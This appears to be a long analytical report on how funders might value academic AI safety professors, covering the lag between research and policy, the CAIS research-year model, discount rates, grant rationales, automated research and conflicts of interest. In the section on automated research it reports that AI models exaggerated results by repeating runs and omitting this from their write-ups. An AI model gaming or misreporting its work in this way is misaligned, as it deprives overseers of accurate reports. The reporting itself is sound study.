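Neither a paper nor a good reputation changes anything by itself. A fair test therefore compares how soon papers appear with how soon a reputation forms, and how soon research changes practice with how soon a reputation influences decisions. Comparing a new hire's research with the influence of someone who became famous 20 years ago makes credibility seem to arrive much sooner than it does.

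### From a paper to a policy document

Machine learning papers appear within months, and authors can post a preprint the day they finish writing. But journal review can take six months to two years, according to Suh, Bang and Han (2025) in *The Shift Towards Preprints in AI Policy Research*. They examined academic papers on AI and policy from 2015 to 2024 and found that authors in the United States, Europe and South Korea all cited preprints more over time.

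Research usually takes much longer to reach official documents. The largest studies of this use Overton, which indexes documents from governments, think tanks and international bodies, along with the research they cite. Fang, Dudek and colleagues (2024) report in *Science cited in policy documents* that, by June 2020, documents in Overton had cited only 3.9 per cent of 18.3 million publications from 2010 to 2019. The share was 6.47 per cent for publications from 2010 and 0.78 per cent for those from 2019, which had had at most 18 months to be cited.

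Overton reports that another study, using a different index and papers from 2008 to 2016, found a share of 5.8 per cent. It adds that papers can take years to enter the policy world, though COVID-19 was a notable exception. Officials can evidently use new research quickly in an emergency.

Szomszor and Adie (2022), in *Overton*, found that the research cited in policy documents was about ten years old on average. A new paper may get its first citation sooner, because the average includes papers that officials keep citing for decades. Adie works for Overton, so he knows its database well but also has an interest in the database's reputation.

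Szomszor and Adie also found that citations peaked seven years after publication for papers from 2005, four years after for those from 2010, and two years after for those from 2015. The database holds more documents from recent years, which they think might explain the pattern, but policymakers may also have become faster at finding research.

All these figures are a poor guide to AI safety. Fang and colleagues found that policy documents had cited 12.34 per cent of publications in the social sciences and humanities, but only 0.93 per cent of those in mathematics and computer science. The figure for conference papers, the main kind of publication in machine learning, was about 0.4 per cent. Szomszor and Adie also had little data on computer science, where only one of 13 subjects had at least 250 cited papers in every year from 2000 to 2020.

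Low citation rates may partly reflect how Overton finds references. It looks them up in Crossref, a register of DOIs (permanent identifiers for publications), where preprints and machine learning conference papers often have no entry. Fang and colleagues left out every publication without a DOI. Their data also end more than two years before ChatGPT's release.

*Evidence for studying interactions between science and policy* (Murat, Fang and colleagues, 2026) uses more recent data but has the same problem with references. It covers 17.5 million documents that were in Overton by June 2025. Only 7.7 per cent had a detectable reference to scholarly work. The share was 31 per cent for think tanks and 4.7 per cent for governments. Murat and colleagues point out that Overton's reference matching puts avoiding false matches ahead of finding every reference, and that officials may consult research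 without citing it.

Research on AI can reach officials much sooner than the Overton studies suggest. Tran and colleagues searched for preprint identifiers as well as DOIs, and found that people commenting to US regulators often cited preprints. A safety paper can therefore reach a regulator within weeks, though it would still be far from changing a rule.

Companies can act even faster on their own research. According to Suh and colleagues, they often use it in products well before it appears in a journal. A company scientist's safety method could change practice before a professor finishes applying for a grant to study the same problem.

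### Krueger's estimate of when academia pays off

David Krueger has given the most specific estimate of how long an academic career takes to prove worthwhile. In *AI x-risk reduction*, he wrote that academia starts to look clearly better than industry within 5 to 10 years. He thought people would need to be quite confident that AI would arrive very soon to prefer a company job. He confirmed to a reader that he was counting from the start of a tenure-track job, and that the range would be more like 10 to 15 years from the start of a doctorate.

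Krueger was estimating when an academic career as a whole, including its students and research, becomes the better choice. He didn't show how he reached the numbers, so they are best read as an informed guess. They are still relevant to credibility because he believed most people could easily achieve more by influencing students, other researchers and decision-makers than through their own research. He made an exception for anyone with a clear research plan and good reason to think it would make a large difference.

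The estimate for doctoral students looks optimistic because it leaves only five years for the doctorate and any temporary research job before the faculty post. Krueger himself first learned about deep learning in 2012 and started at Cambridge in 2021.

It also assumes that the student gets a suitable post. Krueger was willing to move anywhere in the world, but would have reconsidered academia if he couldn't get a post at a university ranked in the top 50 to 100. One reader stressed how hard it is to get a tenure-track job at a top-20 university. Another replied that people who fail can still become research scientists at companies, so they may lose only a couple of years by trying.

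Krueger himself gained influence sooner than his estimate suggests. In 2023, two years after he started at Cambridge, he helped bring about the extinction statement and joined the UK government's Frontier AI Taskforce. He did both without a senior title, since CIFAR still lists him as an assistant professor, the usual rank of a new hire.

But Krueger had begun talking about extinction risk well before 2021. He told the Canadian parliamentary committee that he had been raising it at every opportunity for over a decade. His timing was also lucky, because governments began looking for advisers on AI risk soon after ChatGPT came out. Someone with the same record who had become a professor in 2015 might have waited eight years for a similar chance.

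### From standing to a decision

A professor with standing can influence a government quickly once it wants advice. Yoshua Bengio's team, working to politicians' deadlines, published its interim report six months after the UK commissioned it and the first full edition eight months later. California's expert group, also working to politicians' deadlines, produced a draft in under six months, and the governor signed a law based on the group's work exactly a year after he had asked for that work.

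Legislation usually takes longer. Bengio and colleagues point out that the best AI systems improve significantly from month to month, while a major law typically takes years to draft, negotiate and put into effect. Their example is thresholds based on training computation, which can miss improvements that come from using more computation when a model answers a question. Good advice can therefore become outdated before a law based on it takes effect.

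Even small legislative measures can be slow to pass. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (2026) reports a gap of 445 days between the proposal and enactment of a US law on AI training for government purchasing staff. A provision on research fellowships at the National Weather Service, which mentioned AI as a possible research priority, took 664 days. By comparison, OpenAI released GPT-5.1 less than 100 days after GPT-5.

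These examples make influence look faster than it usually is, because they include only advice and bills that succeeded. The peaks that Szomszor and Adie found for research have the same bias, because they cover only papers that policymakers cited at least once.

### A two-week course for judges

A study of American judges offers a rare measurement of how quickly academics can affect official decisions. From 1976 to 1998, the Law and Economics Center, a university research centre, ran a two-week economics course for federal judges. Its organiser, Henry Manne, raised much of the money from companies and pro-business foundations. The centre paid for judges to stay at a beachside hotel and let them bring their families. The lecturers included the famous economists Milton Friedman and Paul Samuelson.

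*Ideas Have Consequences* (Ash, Chen and Naidu, 2026) examined about 200,000 appeal cases and a million criminal sentences to see whether judges ruled differently after the course. It compared judges who attended in different years, because judges who never attended already differed from those who did. The course took judges in the order they applied and had too few places for most of its first decade, so the year a judge attended depended partly on chance.

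In simplified notation, their basic model is:

Y = J + C + γZ + e

Y is the outcome of a case, such as a vote against a government agency. J stands for the judge's usual tendencies, and C for anything that affected the whole court that year. Z is 1 if the judge had already taken the course and 0 if not, γ is the effect of the course, and e covers everything else. Courts assign cases more or less at random, so γ is unlikely to result from judges receiving different cases after attending.

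After the course, appeal judges used about 0.3 standard deviations more economics language in their opinions. They voted against federal labour and environmental agencies 16 to 17 percentage points more often. Trial judges became about 6 percentage points more likely to send a convicted defendant to prison.

The changes appeared soon after judges attended the course. The effect on language was statistically significant for three years and the effect on prison sentences for about two. Ash and colleagues couldn't measure long-term effects reliably with this method because the judges in the comparison group eventually attended too.

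The result for votes against agencies is less certain than its size suggests. In three of the four main versions of the analysis, attendees' votes were already following a different trend in the three years before the course. Some judges may have signed up because their views were changing anyway. The earlier difference in trend disappeared after small changes to the method, but Ash and colleagues couldn't rule out that judges had signed up for this reason. The effects on votes and language also did not hold up in versions that gave more weight to courts and years with more cases.

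Ash and colleagues suggest that the lecturers persuaded judges partly because they had academic reputations to defend. A judge who suspected the sponsors' motives could still expect a respected economist to report an analysis honestly. This is plausible, but nobody ran the same course with lecturers from companies or campaign groups. Two weeks of teaching, a pleasant hotel and the invitations the centre sent afterwards could also have influenced the judges.

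The course worked quickly because its lecturers had already built their reputations over decades. Samuelson and Friedman had each been publishing research since the 1930s, in a discipline established long before that. Manne had no existing relationships with federal judges, yet the centre ran its first course for them in 1976, two years after it opened. The course could change one judge within a year or so, but it took until 1990 for 40 per cent of federal judges to attend.

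Safety professors could run similar short courses for officials, but they shouldn't expect the same results. AI safety is a younger subject, and experts disagree more about its basic claims than economists did about supply and demand. Judges also rule on cases all the time, so they can use a new idea almost at once, while a legislator who takes a course on AI may wait years for a relevant bill.

### Three people starting in 2027

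The table gives rough dates for three people who start work on AI safety in 2027: a new doctoral student, a new hire and an established professor moving into the field. The dates assume that each of them succeeds.

| | Doctoral student | New hire | Established professor |
|---|---|---|---|
| First safety paper | 2028–29 | 2027–28 | 2027–28 |
| Policy documents cite the research most | 2030–36 | 2029–35 | 2029–35 |
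| Standing | Faculty post in 2032–34, tenure in 2038–40 | Tenure in about 2033 | Already has it |
| Influence on decisions through standing | 2037–42 | 2032–37 | 2027–28 |

The citation dates use the two-to-seven-year delays that Szomszor and Adie found. The last row uses Krueger's ranges for the student and the new hire, although he was estimating the payoff from the whole career. The established professor's date comes from Bengio and the California group, so it depends on a government asking for help.

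The new hire will publish a paper years before gaining credibility, because other researchers need to see several good papers before they think highly of someone. It is much less clear whether the research or the credibility will have an effect first. The research could affect policy in 2029 or in 2035, while credibility might bring influence in 2032 or, if the new hire is as fortunate as Krueger, in 2029. Funding such a post mainly because credibility is supposed to come first would be a mistake.

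The claim that credibility arrives sooner than research results holds much better for established professors. Bengio joined the UK Taskforce's advisory board within months of starting to warn publicly about extinction, which is less time than most research takes to change anything. His reputation came from decades of papers, but a funder who supports someone like him doesn't have to wait for those. The professor already has a post and a reputation, so the funder is paying for them to spend more time on AI safety.

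The doctoral student waits longest and may not have time to benefit from a professorship. Krueger now thinks superintelligent AI is about five years away unless people act to stop it. If he is right, a student who starts today would finish the doctorate around when it arrived, and a new hire would only just have reached the early end of his range. A student in a hurry might do better joining a government team, as Nitarshan Rajkumar did when he paused his doctorate in 2023.

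Useful research can also build credibility faster than a career does. People in AI policy were widely citing METR's measurements of task length within two years of their publication, and few of them had needed to know where METR's staff had studied. A new hire could gain attention the same way, with one result that policymakers need, long before coming up for tenure. Those who can't wait for that can rely on other people's standing, as Krueger did with the extinction statement.

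## How timeline-based valuations count a professor

A funder choosing between a professor and a doctoral student has to compare benefits that arrive in different years. The sooner AI could transform society, the less the later benefits are worth. A valuation that counts only research may therefore give a different result from one that also counts influence.

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) published a model for such comparisons in 2023 and used it in *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* to rank training programmes for students. The same model can be used to value a professor, and it shows what a research-only valuation leaves out.

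### Counting in research years

The model's unit is the quality-adjusted research year, or QARY. One QARY is 2,000 hours of research done now by a research scientist of average ability, at the peak of their productivity, on a subject as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness (making AI systems resist inputs designed to fool them). The model adjusts other people's work up or down from there. In short notation, one person's career is worth

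QARYs = E × A × ∫ L(t) R(t) P(t) D(t) S(t) dt

with the integral running from now (t = 0) to 60 years ahead.

| Factor | Meaning |
|---|---|
| E, scientist-equivalence | Value of an hour of work in this job, compared with a research scientist's |
| A, ability | Research ability, compared with the average in machine learning |
| L, research labour | Share of a full working year spent on research |
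| R, relevance | Value of the subject, compared with adversarial robustness |
| P, productivity | Output, compared with the person's own peak |
| D, time discount | Value of research in year t, compared with research now |
| S, staying in AI | Chance that the person still works in AI |

CAIS illustrates the model with a programme that spends $200,000 on ten undergraduates who will graduate in two years. Each has a 2 per cent chance of becoming a research scientist, so E is 0.02. If every other factor is 1, each student is worth 0.02 × 58 = 1.16 QARYs. Without the programme they would have worked on something irrelevant to safety (R = 0), so the whole amount counts as a benefit. The ten students produce 11.6 QARYs, or 58 per $1 million.

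For comparison, CAIS also estimated the value of paying one talented scientist $500,000 to spend a year researching trojans, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave. It assumed that the scientist had ten times the average ability and that the subject was ten times as relevant as adversarial robustness. The result is 100 QARYs, or 84 after small reductions for delay and productivity.

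CAIS warns that most of its inputs are rough guesses made after "a short moment of thought". It also acknowledges that the unit gives no value to work by politicians, lobbyists or military leaders, so it also leaves out a professor's influence on them.

Advising policymakers can even lower a professor's score. If a full-time researcher starts spending one day a week briefing ministers, L falls from 1 to 0.8 and the score falls by a fifth, because the model subtracts the lost research time but doesn't count any benefit from the briefings.

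### What the weight of 10 contains

CAIS gives a research scientist a weight of 1, a professor 10, and a research engineer or doctoral student 0.1. An hour of a professor's work therefore counts as much as ten hours of otherwise similar work by a scientist. If the talented scientist in the trojans example were a professor, the year would be worth about 840 QARYs instead of 84.

The weight could already include some influence. It shouldn't reflect talent, because ability has its own factor, but a professor also supervises students and helps decide what other researchers work on. A rough calculation with the model's own numbers suggests how much of the 10 students could explain:

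- The professor's own research counts for 1.
- A lab of ten doctoral students, at 0.1 each, adds another 1.
- Krueger's guess about how many researchers an academic trains comes to two a year. CAIS gives a new graduate an expected weight of 0.67, and its discount makes a long career worth about 4.5 years of research today. Two graduates are therefore worth 2 × 0.67 × 4.5, or about 6.

The total is 8, excluding the professor's influence outside the lab. This is generous, since some of the students would have gone into safety research anyway and others will leave it. But research and training could still account for most of the weight. Influence on other machine learning researchers might make up the rest. Influence on policymakers shouldn't count, because CAIS set out to count only benefits to technical safety research.

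A funder could therefore add a separate figure for policy influence with little risk of counting it twice. Adding a separate figure for the professor's students would be a mistake unless the funder also reduced the weight of 10.

CAIS tested the effect of making the gap between scientists and other researchers about three times larger or smaller, which would put a professor's weight at about 32 or 3. Most of its results for student programmes hardly changed, partly because few students become professors. An expected weight of 0.67 implies at most a 6.7 per cent chance of a professorship. The test offers little reassurance to a funder valuing the professorship itself, because that estimate would rise or fall in direct proportion to the weight.

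### The price of delay

In the CAIS model, a year of research that starts next year is worth 20 per cent less than one that starts today, so D(t) = 0.8^t. CAIS bases this research discount rate on how new subjects in machine learning grow. Growth is often exponential at first, and one more person matters much more in a field of three researchers than in a field of 300. CAIS suggests that mechanistic interpretability might now have 20 per cent more researchers if it had begun a year earlier. CAIS also considers a rate of 30 per cent plausible, and notes that short AI timelines would be another reason for a high rate.

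With a discount of this size, a career that started today and never ended would be worth only 4.5 years of current research. If it started in eight years, about when a third-year undergraduate might finish a doctorate, it would be worth 0.75 years.

Some people would reverse the discount, because they think the most useful safety research needs more advanced models than we have now. Someone who thought research gained 20 per cent in value each year would trade one year of research today for 0.23 of a year in eight years' time, while CAIS would want six years.

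Readers of Krueger's 2022 post about academia proposed similar penalties for delay. In *AI x-risk reduction*, he had argued that people concerned about AI probably have more leverage if timelines are long, and said he was pessimistic about humanity's chances if they are short. One reader thought each person would have far less influence on long timelines because more people would be working on safety. If the safety community kept growing at its current pace, a world with 20 years left might see almost 1,000 times as much total effort as a world with five.

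This reader guessed that the value of an impact falls about tenfold for each decade of delay, because crowding alone would reduce it 20-fold but the problem might be twice as tractable if there is more time. Another reader guessed a three- to fivefold fall per decade, without ruling out tenfold, and pointed to *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, in which Owen Cotton-Barratt (2015) argued that, all else being equal, earlier work is better because we don't know when a risk will arrive, extra work has diminishing returns, and more people will probably work on the problem later.

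These penalties are easier to compare as annual rates.

| Value lost over ten years | Annual discount |
|---|---|
| Divided by 3 | 10% |
| Divided by 5 | 15% |
| Divided by 9.3 | 20% (CAIS's default) |
| Divided by 10 | 21% |
| Divided by 35 | 30% |

The tenfold guess nearly matches CAIS's rate, since 0.8 to the tenth power is 0.107. The agreement isn't strong confirmation, because both estimates rely on the idea that a growing field makes each researcher less important.

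That idea also may not apply to credibility. More safety researchers means more people competing to advise the government, but the government may also have more decisions to make. Advice in 2032 could be worth more than advice in 2027 if the legislature writes the law in 2032. *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage?* argues that the usual case for concentrating on short timelines misses major considerations on the other side, and that which timelines to focus on depends on the problem and the resource someone has. Reputation and research time are different resources, so a funder shouldn't assume that they lose value at the same rate.

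### When influence is worth more than research

CAIS suggested that funders could set a fixed exchange rate between QARYs and other benefits. An example with invented inputs shows how this would affect the value assigned to a professor.

Suppose a professor's research is worth 1 unit a year from year s, and their counterfactual influence is worth w units a year from year a. Both stop mattering in year T, when AI either takes over the work or makes the important decisions irreversible. At CAIS's 20 per cent discount, the values today are

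research = (0.8^s − 0.8^T) / ln 1.25

influence = w × (0.8^a − 0.8^T) / ln 1.25

The denominators cancel, so influence is the larger return when

w > (0.8^s − 0.8^T) / (0.8^a − 0.8^T)

In this example, research begins after one year (s = 1) for everyone. An established professor has influence immediately (a = 0), while a new hire needs four years (a = 4). If T is 5, the new hire's threshold is (0.8 − 0.328) / (0.410 − 0.328), or 5.8, so a year of the new hire's influence would have to be worth almost six years of their research. The established professor's threshold is 0.70.

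The next table gives the threshold for w at different discount rates.

| Annual discount | New hire, T = 5 | New hire, T = 15 | Established professor, T = 5 | Established professor, T = 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0 | 1.3 | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| 10% | 4.7 | 1.5 | 0.76 | 0.87 |
| 20% | 5.8 | 2.0 | 0.70 | 0.79 |
| 30% | 7.4 | 3.0 | 0.64 | 0.70 |

For the new hire, timelines matter more than the discount rate. With five years left, the threshold is 4.0 even without a discount, because the new hire has four years to do useful research but only one year to use any influence. With 15 years left and CAIS's discount, the threshold falls to 2.0. The established professor's threshold stays below 1 throughout, because their influence starts before their research does.

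A funder who is unsure about timelines shouldn't average the thresholds. If T is equally likely to be 5 or 15, the correct threshold is 2.7, not 3.9, the average of 5.8 and 2.0. The longer scenario counts for more because the new hire would have much more influence in it.

Other inputs could change the answer. Four years to gain influence is optimistic for a typical new hire, and if it took five years and AI arrived in five, no value of w would be high enough. But the example also treats research as useful as soon as it begins. If research took two more years to change what anyone did (s = 3), the new hire's threshold at T = 5 would fall from 5.8 to 2.25.

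Under the formula, if a year of influence is worth the same as a year of research (w = 1) and T is 5, a valuation that counts only research would miss 59 per cent of an established professor's value but only 15 per cent of a new hire's. There is no good estimate of w, but it could plausibly exceed 0.7 for someone whom governments already ask for advice. A value of 5.8 seems very high for a new hire whose influence, like Krueger's in 2023, is hard to separate from other people's.

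### What funders say they are paying for

Funders don't necessarily rely on a formula that leaves out influence. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) has published its reasons for two major university grants, and in both cases they include a return other than research.

In 2016 Open Philanthropy recommended $5,555,550 over five years to launch Stuart Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley. Some of the reasons it gave in *UC Berkeley Center for Human-Compatible AI* (2016) concern research. The centre would let people already working on AI safety spend more time on it, and would make it easier for others to learn about the subject and perhaps change careers. Open Philanthropy also hoped that a well-funded centre at a major university would "solidify the place of this work" within machine learning and AI.

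Open Philanthropy also considered Russell's standing. It described him as an effective communicator with a good reputation throughout the field, and as more focused on the risks of advanced AI than any comparably senior mainstream academic that it knew of. It gave a 50 per cent chance that, two years later, the centre would be spending at least $2 million a year and at least one of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers would think the centre had a reasonably good reputation.

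The audience in these reasons is other researchers, not policymakers. Open Philanthropy later supported Russell's public influence more directly by recommending $17,000 for a publicity firm to promote his book *Human Compatible*, an amount equal to about 0.3 per cent of the original grant to his centre. Good Ventures' short notice of a much larger renewal, *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence* (2021), mentions only research and student training as uses for almost $12 million.

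The 2019 grant to Georgetown University was mainly meant to influence policy. In *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* (2019), Open Philanthropy says it recommended $55 million over five years, about ten times the original Berkeley grant, for a new think tank known as CSET. It wanted policymakers to have good advice about AI before governments made major decisions, and considered this one of the most promising ways to reduce the risks.

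Open Philanthropy spoke to leaders in defence, intelligence and policymaking to check whether CSET's first director, Jason Matheny, had credibility with the people he was supposed to advise. It concluded that they respected him and thought him well informed. Matheny, who later led RAND, had run the US intelligence community's research agency and was not a professor. Two of the seven other team members Open Philanthropy listed were professors, and one of those had also been a judge for 15 years. Most of the team's credibility seems to have come from government experience, although the university may have helped CSET look independent.

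Open Philanthropy's reservations, like its reasons, were about influence. It worried that it might be too early to give useful advice, and that drawing attention to AI could lead to premature and harmful regulation, which would make w in the example negative. It also said it would have to reconsider its support if Matheny left, which suggests that it attributed much of the return to him.

These two grants show that at least one major funder considered credibility, but not that it valued credibility correctly, since neither explanation included a numerical estimate of influence or a comparison between the university and another place where the same people could work.

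Coefficient Giving has since collected evidence on a different kind of influence. Its capacity-building team, which tries to get more people working on catastrophic risks, gave away more than $150 million in 2025. In 2026 a member of the team argued that this work was still underrated. A researcher who spends a little time persuading an equally talented friend to enter the field may add a second career's worth of work to it.

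The argument relies partly on a 2023 survey of 329 people who worked on catastrophic risks or seemed likely to. Respondents named the four most important influences on their careers without choosing from a list. Sixty per cent named at least one programme or organisation that the team funded. University groups were the most common answer at 25 per cent, followed by 80,000 Hours at 20 per cent. The university groups are mostly student societies, so the result is not evidence for hiring professors.

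Some respondents named writers with university posts. Five per cent named the philosopher William MacAskill's writing, and 4 per cent each named Nick Bostrom's, Toby Ord's and Peter Singer's. But 11 per cent named Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote about AI risk for many years without a faculty post. The published list of common answers has no separate entry for professors who taught or supervised the respondents.

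The survey was unlikely to detect much academic credibility. It covered people already in or near the field and left out the officials and sceptical machine learning researchers whom a professor might be best placed to persuade. Its questions were also about careers, so the answers would not show that a professor had changed a law.

Influence on careers can be slow. In one of the team's case studies, Marius Hobbhahn received a copy of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in his first week at university in 2015 and started Apollo Research in 2023. At CAIS's discount rate, a benefit that takes eight years to arrive keeps only 17 per cent of its value.

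### When AI systems do the research

All these valuations treat a year of human research as a stable unit. This assumption is becoming harder to defend because AI systems can now do some of the research.

Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested how well AI models design experiments and interpret the results in *TasteVal*. They wrote eight new AI research problems, on subjects such as choosing training data and making models resist hostile prompts. The model being tested proposed experiments, and a separate AI coder ran them on a single advanced chip, with a limit of 40 hours of computing. Twenty-four human experts, at least two per problem, worked with the same coder and limits, and their best attempt on each problem set the standard.

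The top expert needed on average 2.3 times as much computing as the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, to reach the same score (95 per cent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). An attempt cost $282 on average for the model and $9,123 for an expert. Since December 2025, the leading models' efficiency on these problems has doubled about every three months, while the quality of their final results has doubled about every 15 months.

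The problems were deliberately easy to score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method for four of them, the two models they tested became roughly half as efficient, though with so few problems the drop could be chance. They did not test whether a model can choose a problem worth solving, which is a large part of a professor's job.

Researchers found no component new to the literature in 540 of the models' final submissions. They found none in the experts' submissions either, so the result is not evidence of a human advantage.

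Models seem weaker when they have to find a new method themselves. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) gave two models 3,000 hours of computing each and asked them to invent a training technique that could match one in a recent paper they had not seen. After an adjustment for slower training, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain, and Claude Fable 5 did not improve performance at all.

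Both models also exaggerated their results. They repeated almost identical training runs until random variation produced a better score, then said little or nothing about the repeated runs in their write-ups. Owen and Bye concluded that a person would have to check all of the AI's research carefully.

Safety research has the same division between what is easy and hard to measure. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) covers ten known ways models misbehave and uses 28 human safety researchers for comparison. Its findings apply to problems that public benchmarks or automated audits can measure, and may not extend to open-ended research that is hard to supervise.

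*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) gives a reason to worry about the open-ended part. AI systems that do research may make the same mistakes if they share the same training. Because that training rewards work that people approve of, the remaining errors are likely to be the ones reviewers find hardest to spot. The systems could then produce a convincing but false case that a dangerous system is safe, even without trying to deceive anyone.

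Automation could therefore raise or lower the value of a professor's research. In the invented example, suppose AI cuts the value of the new hire's research by three-quarters from year 3, because anyone can get similar work cheaply. The threshold for influence falls from 5.8 to 4.1 if T is 5, and from 2.0 to 1.1 if T is 15. If AI instead makes the new hire four times as productive from year 3, because they are good at choosing problems and checking the answers, the threshold rises to 12.5 if T is 5, and to 5.9 if T is 15.

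The first possibility seems more likely for experiments with a clear score, where a funder could buy more AI research. The second seems more likely for problems where someone has to decide what to measure and whether to believe the result. So a funder considering a new post should ask which kind of research the candidate does.

Academic credibility might also become more useful if AI produces more research than policymakers can judge. They would need someone they trust to say which results are sound. A professor with a record of careful checking could do that, as could an evaluation group such as METR. But a professor who vouched for automated research without checking it would lend credibility to any errors it contained.

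Automated research may also shorten the time in which any of this matters. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their trend into the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation, not a forecast. If T were only two years for a post that starts in 2027, a new hire who needed four years to gain influence would never have any, while the established professor's threshold would fall to 0.44.

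## What academic credibility depends on and how it is lost

People believe professors partly because they assume professors are independent, that other experts have examined their work, and that tenure lets them criticise powerful organisations. These assumptions are only partly true in computer science, and people who stop believing them have less reason to listen to professors.

In *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Chesterman and Loy argue that academic authority comes less from individual credentials than from practices that scholars maintain together, such as peer review, openness about methods and professional autonomy. If so, much of a professor's credibility depends on colleagues, whose mistakes can damage it. One peer-reviewed article in a materials science journal began "Certainly, here is a possible introduction for your topic",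 which its authors had evidently copied from a chatbot.

Chesterman and Loy also think AI is weakening the authority of universities, because academics struggle to reproduce or dispute what companies report about their closed models. Chesterman and Loy want universities to stop competing at the technological frontier and concentrate on judging research quality, tracking where findings come from and acting as a counterweight to private interests. Both work at the National University of Singapore, so they have an interest in finding a role that universities can keep. Non-profits such as METR already do some of the judging they propose for universities.

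### Company money in computer science

Many computer science professors have received money from the companies they might need to criticise. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020) searched the websites and CVs of 267 tenure-track professors at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley for ties to 14 large technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. It looked for grants, awards, student funding and past jobs, including internships and consulting.

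They couldn't find enough information on about 45 per cent of the professors. In the table, the first percentage excludes those professors, and the one in brackets is the share of the whole group.

| Group | Professors | Direct company funding | Any financial tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| All computer science | 267 | 52% (29%) | 84% (47%) |
| Works on AI | 135 | 58% (36%) | 88% (56%) |
| Has published on AI ethics | 49 | 58% (39%) | 97% (65%) |

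Between 47 and 91 per cent of the 267 professors had a tie, depending on how many of those with missing information had one. Ties are common even at the low end of that range, but a summer internship many years ago counts the same as a large current grant. Professors who wrote about ethics were also no more likely to have direct funding than AI professors in general, so there is no sign that companies singled them out. The figures end in 2020, cover four elite universities and don't separate out safety faculty.

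Abdalla and Abdalla worry that people who need grants will choose questions their funders like, perhaps without noticing. They don't accuse individual professors of dishonesty, and they say they can't prove that companies set out to influence professors. They compare the situation with the tobacco industry's funding of research. The industry's research council said in 1986 that it had spent more than $130 million on independent research, which had led to nearly 2,600 papers. Much of that research was good, but the people who chose the projects, often lawyers, refused to fund proposals that acknowledged that smoking was dangerous.

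Philip Morris also looked for European scientists with no previous connection to tobacco who might testify against rules on second-hand smoke. These scientists were useful because they looked independent, although taking the company's money ended their independence.

The comparison with tobacco has limits, as Abdalla and Abdalla acknowledge. Lawsuits uncovered documents that exposed the industry's motives, and nobody has comparable documents from technology companies. AI also brings benefits that cigarettes don't, and researchers often need a company's cooperation to study its systems.

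Some academics told critics of company funding that peer review was enough protection against bias. The critics replied that health research had peer review too, and health researchers didn't consider it a solution. They also think disclosure is too weak, and would rather end or severely limit academics' financial relationships with companies. Doing so would protect independence better, but it would also exclude many of the people who understand AI best. Disclosure is a reasonable minimum, since it lets a policymaker treat a funded professor's advice with more caution.

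### Interests that readers can't see

Professors don't always disclose their interests, even when they write about policy. In 2024 Rishi Bommasani and 16 other researchers published *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, which argued that governments should have strong evidence of a risk before they commit to far-reaching policies. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, point out that five of the 17 had company affiliations that the article did not mention. One was a vice-president of AI research at Meta, and others had co-founded companies such as Databricks. A note added in October 2024 said that several authors had "unlisted affiliations", but did not name the companies.

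Fei-Fei Li, a co-founder of the AI company World Labs, was one of the five. Her criticism of SB 1047 was useful to the bill's opponents partly because it came from a Stanford professor and not from a company. Casper and colleagues don't show that World Labs affected her views, and people could assess her reasons for themselves. But a legislator who knew about her company might have given them less weight.

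Casper and colleagues also argue that industries have often tried to delay regulation by calling for more evidence. They print three unlabelled quotations and ask readers to guess the sources. One is from a cancer doctor who testified to Congress about tobacco in 1965, and another is from a 1990 paper against action on climate change. The third is from a 2024 letter to Governor Newsom about AI regulation from Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress. Lofgren had also helped lead the House committee members who complained about the quality of AI safety research.

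The quotations sound alike, but that doesn't show that Lofgren was wrong, because sometimes the evidence really is missing. Krueger, who wrote *Pitfalls* with two co-authors, campaigns for international limits on AI, so readers should take his position into account too.

### Bengio's appeal to company staff

In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, an open letter that Transformer published on 8 October, Yoshua Bengio (2026) urged safety-minded staff to quit the companies building the most advanced AI. This went further than asking people to disclose their ties to companies. He acknowledged that staff have far more information and resources there than outsiders do. But he thought their safety work was not slowing a dangerous race enough, because it sometimes conflicts with the company's main goal of releasing the next model.

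Few people who still work at these companies could publish a letter like that. Bengio had briefed the United Nations Security Council shortly before, and he wrote that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic had given very similar speeches. By then governments no longer needed a professor to warn them about AI, but Bengio could add that the two men had not done enough about the danger they described. He also told the Security Council that the companies had no convincing technical solutions.

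Bengio also admitted that for a long time he had played down colleagues' warnings because he didn't want to believe that his life's work could do harm. He was a tenured professor throughout that period, and the academic freedom that allowed him to criticise AI didn't remove his reluctance to do so. A professor who has built a career on a technology can be biased in its favour without taking any company's money.

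He also had a stake in the appeal. In 2025 he founded LawZero, a non-profit trying to build AI that is safe by design, and he told readers that it needed "people like you". Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to its work. He was open about this stake, so readers could take it into account.

Bengio pointed staff towards a non-profit rather than university jobs. Joe Benton had made a similar choice a few weeks earlier. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026), he says that competition pushes every leading company to invest too little in safety, and that he is joining METR. People who want independence from AI companies evidently don't think they need a university to get it.

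### Donors and the safety community

Safety researchers who avoid company money often depend on a small number of philanthropists instead. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Ahmed and colleagues describe AI safety as a community with its own values and ways of producing knowledge. They studied its online forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. They argue that these activities reinforce each other, and that members carry the community's ideas into companies, universities and policy organisations.

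A shared background matters for credibility because a policymaker who hears the same warning from a professor, a think tank and a company scientist may take it as three independent opinions. If all three learned it in the same community, it is closer to one opinion, though that doesn't make it false. Ahmed and colleagues chose not to examine other groups in depth, such as researchers who concentrate on AI's present harms, so their work can't show that AI safety is unusually close-knit.

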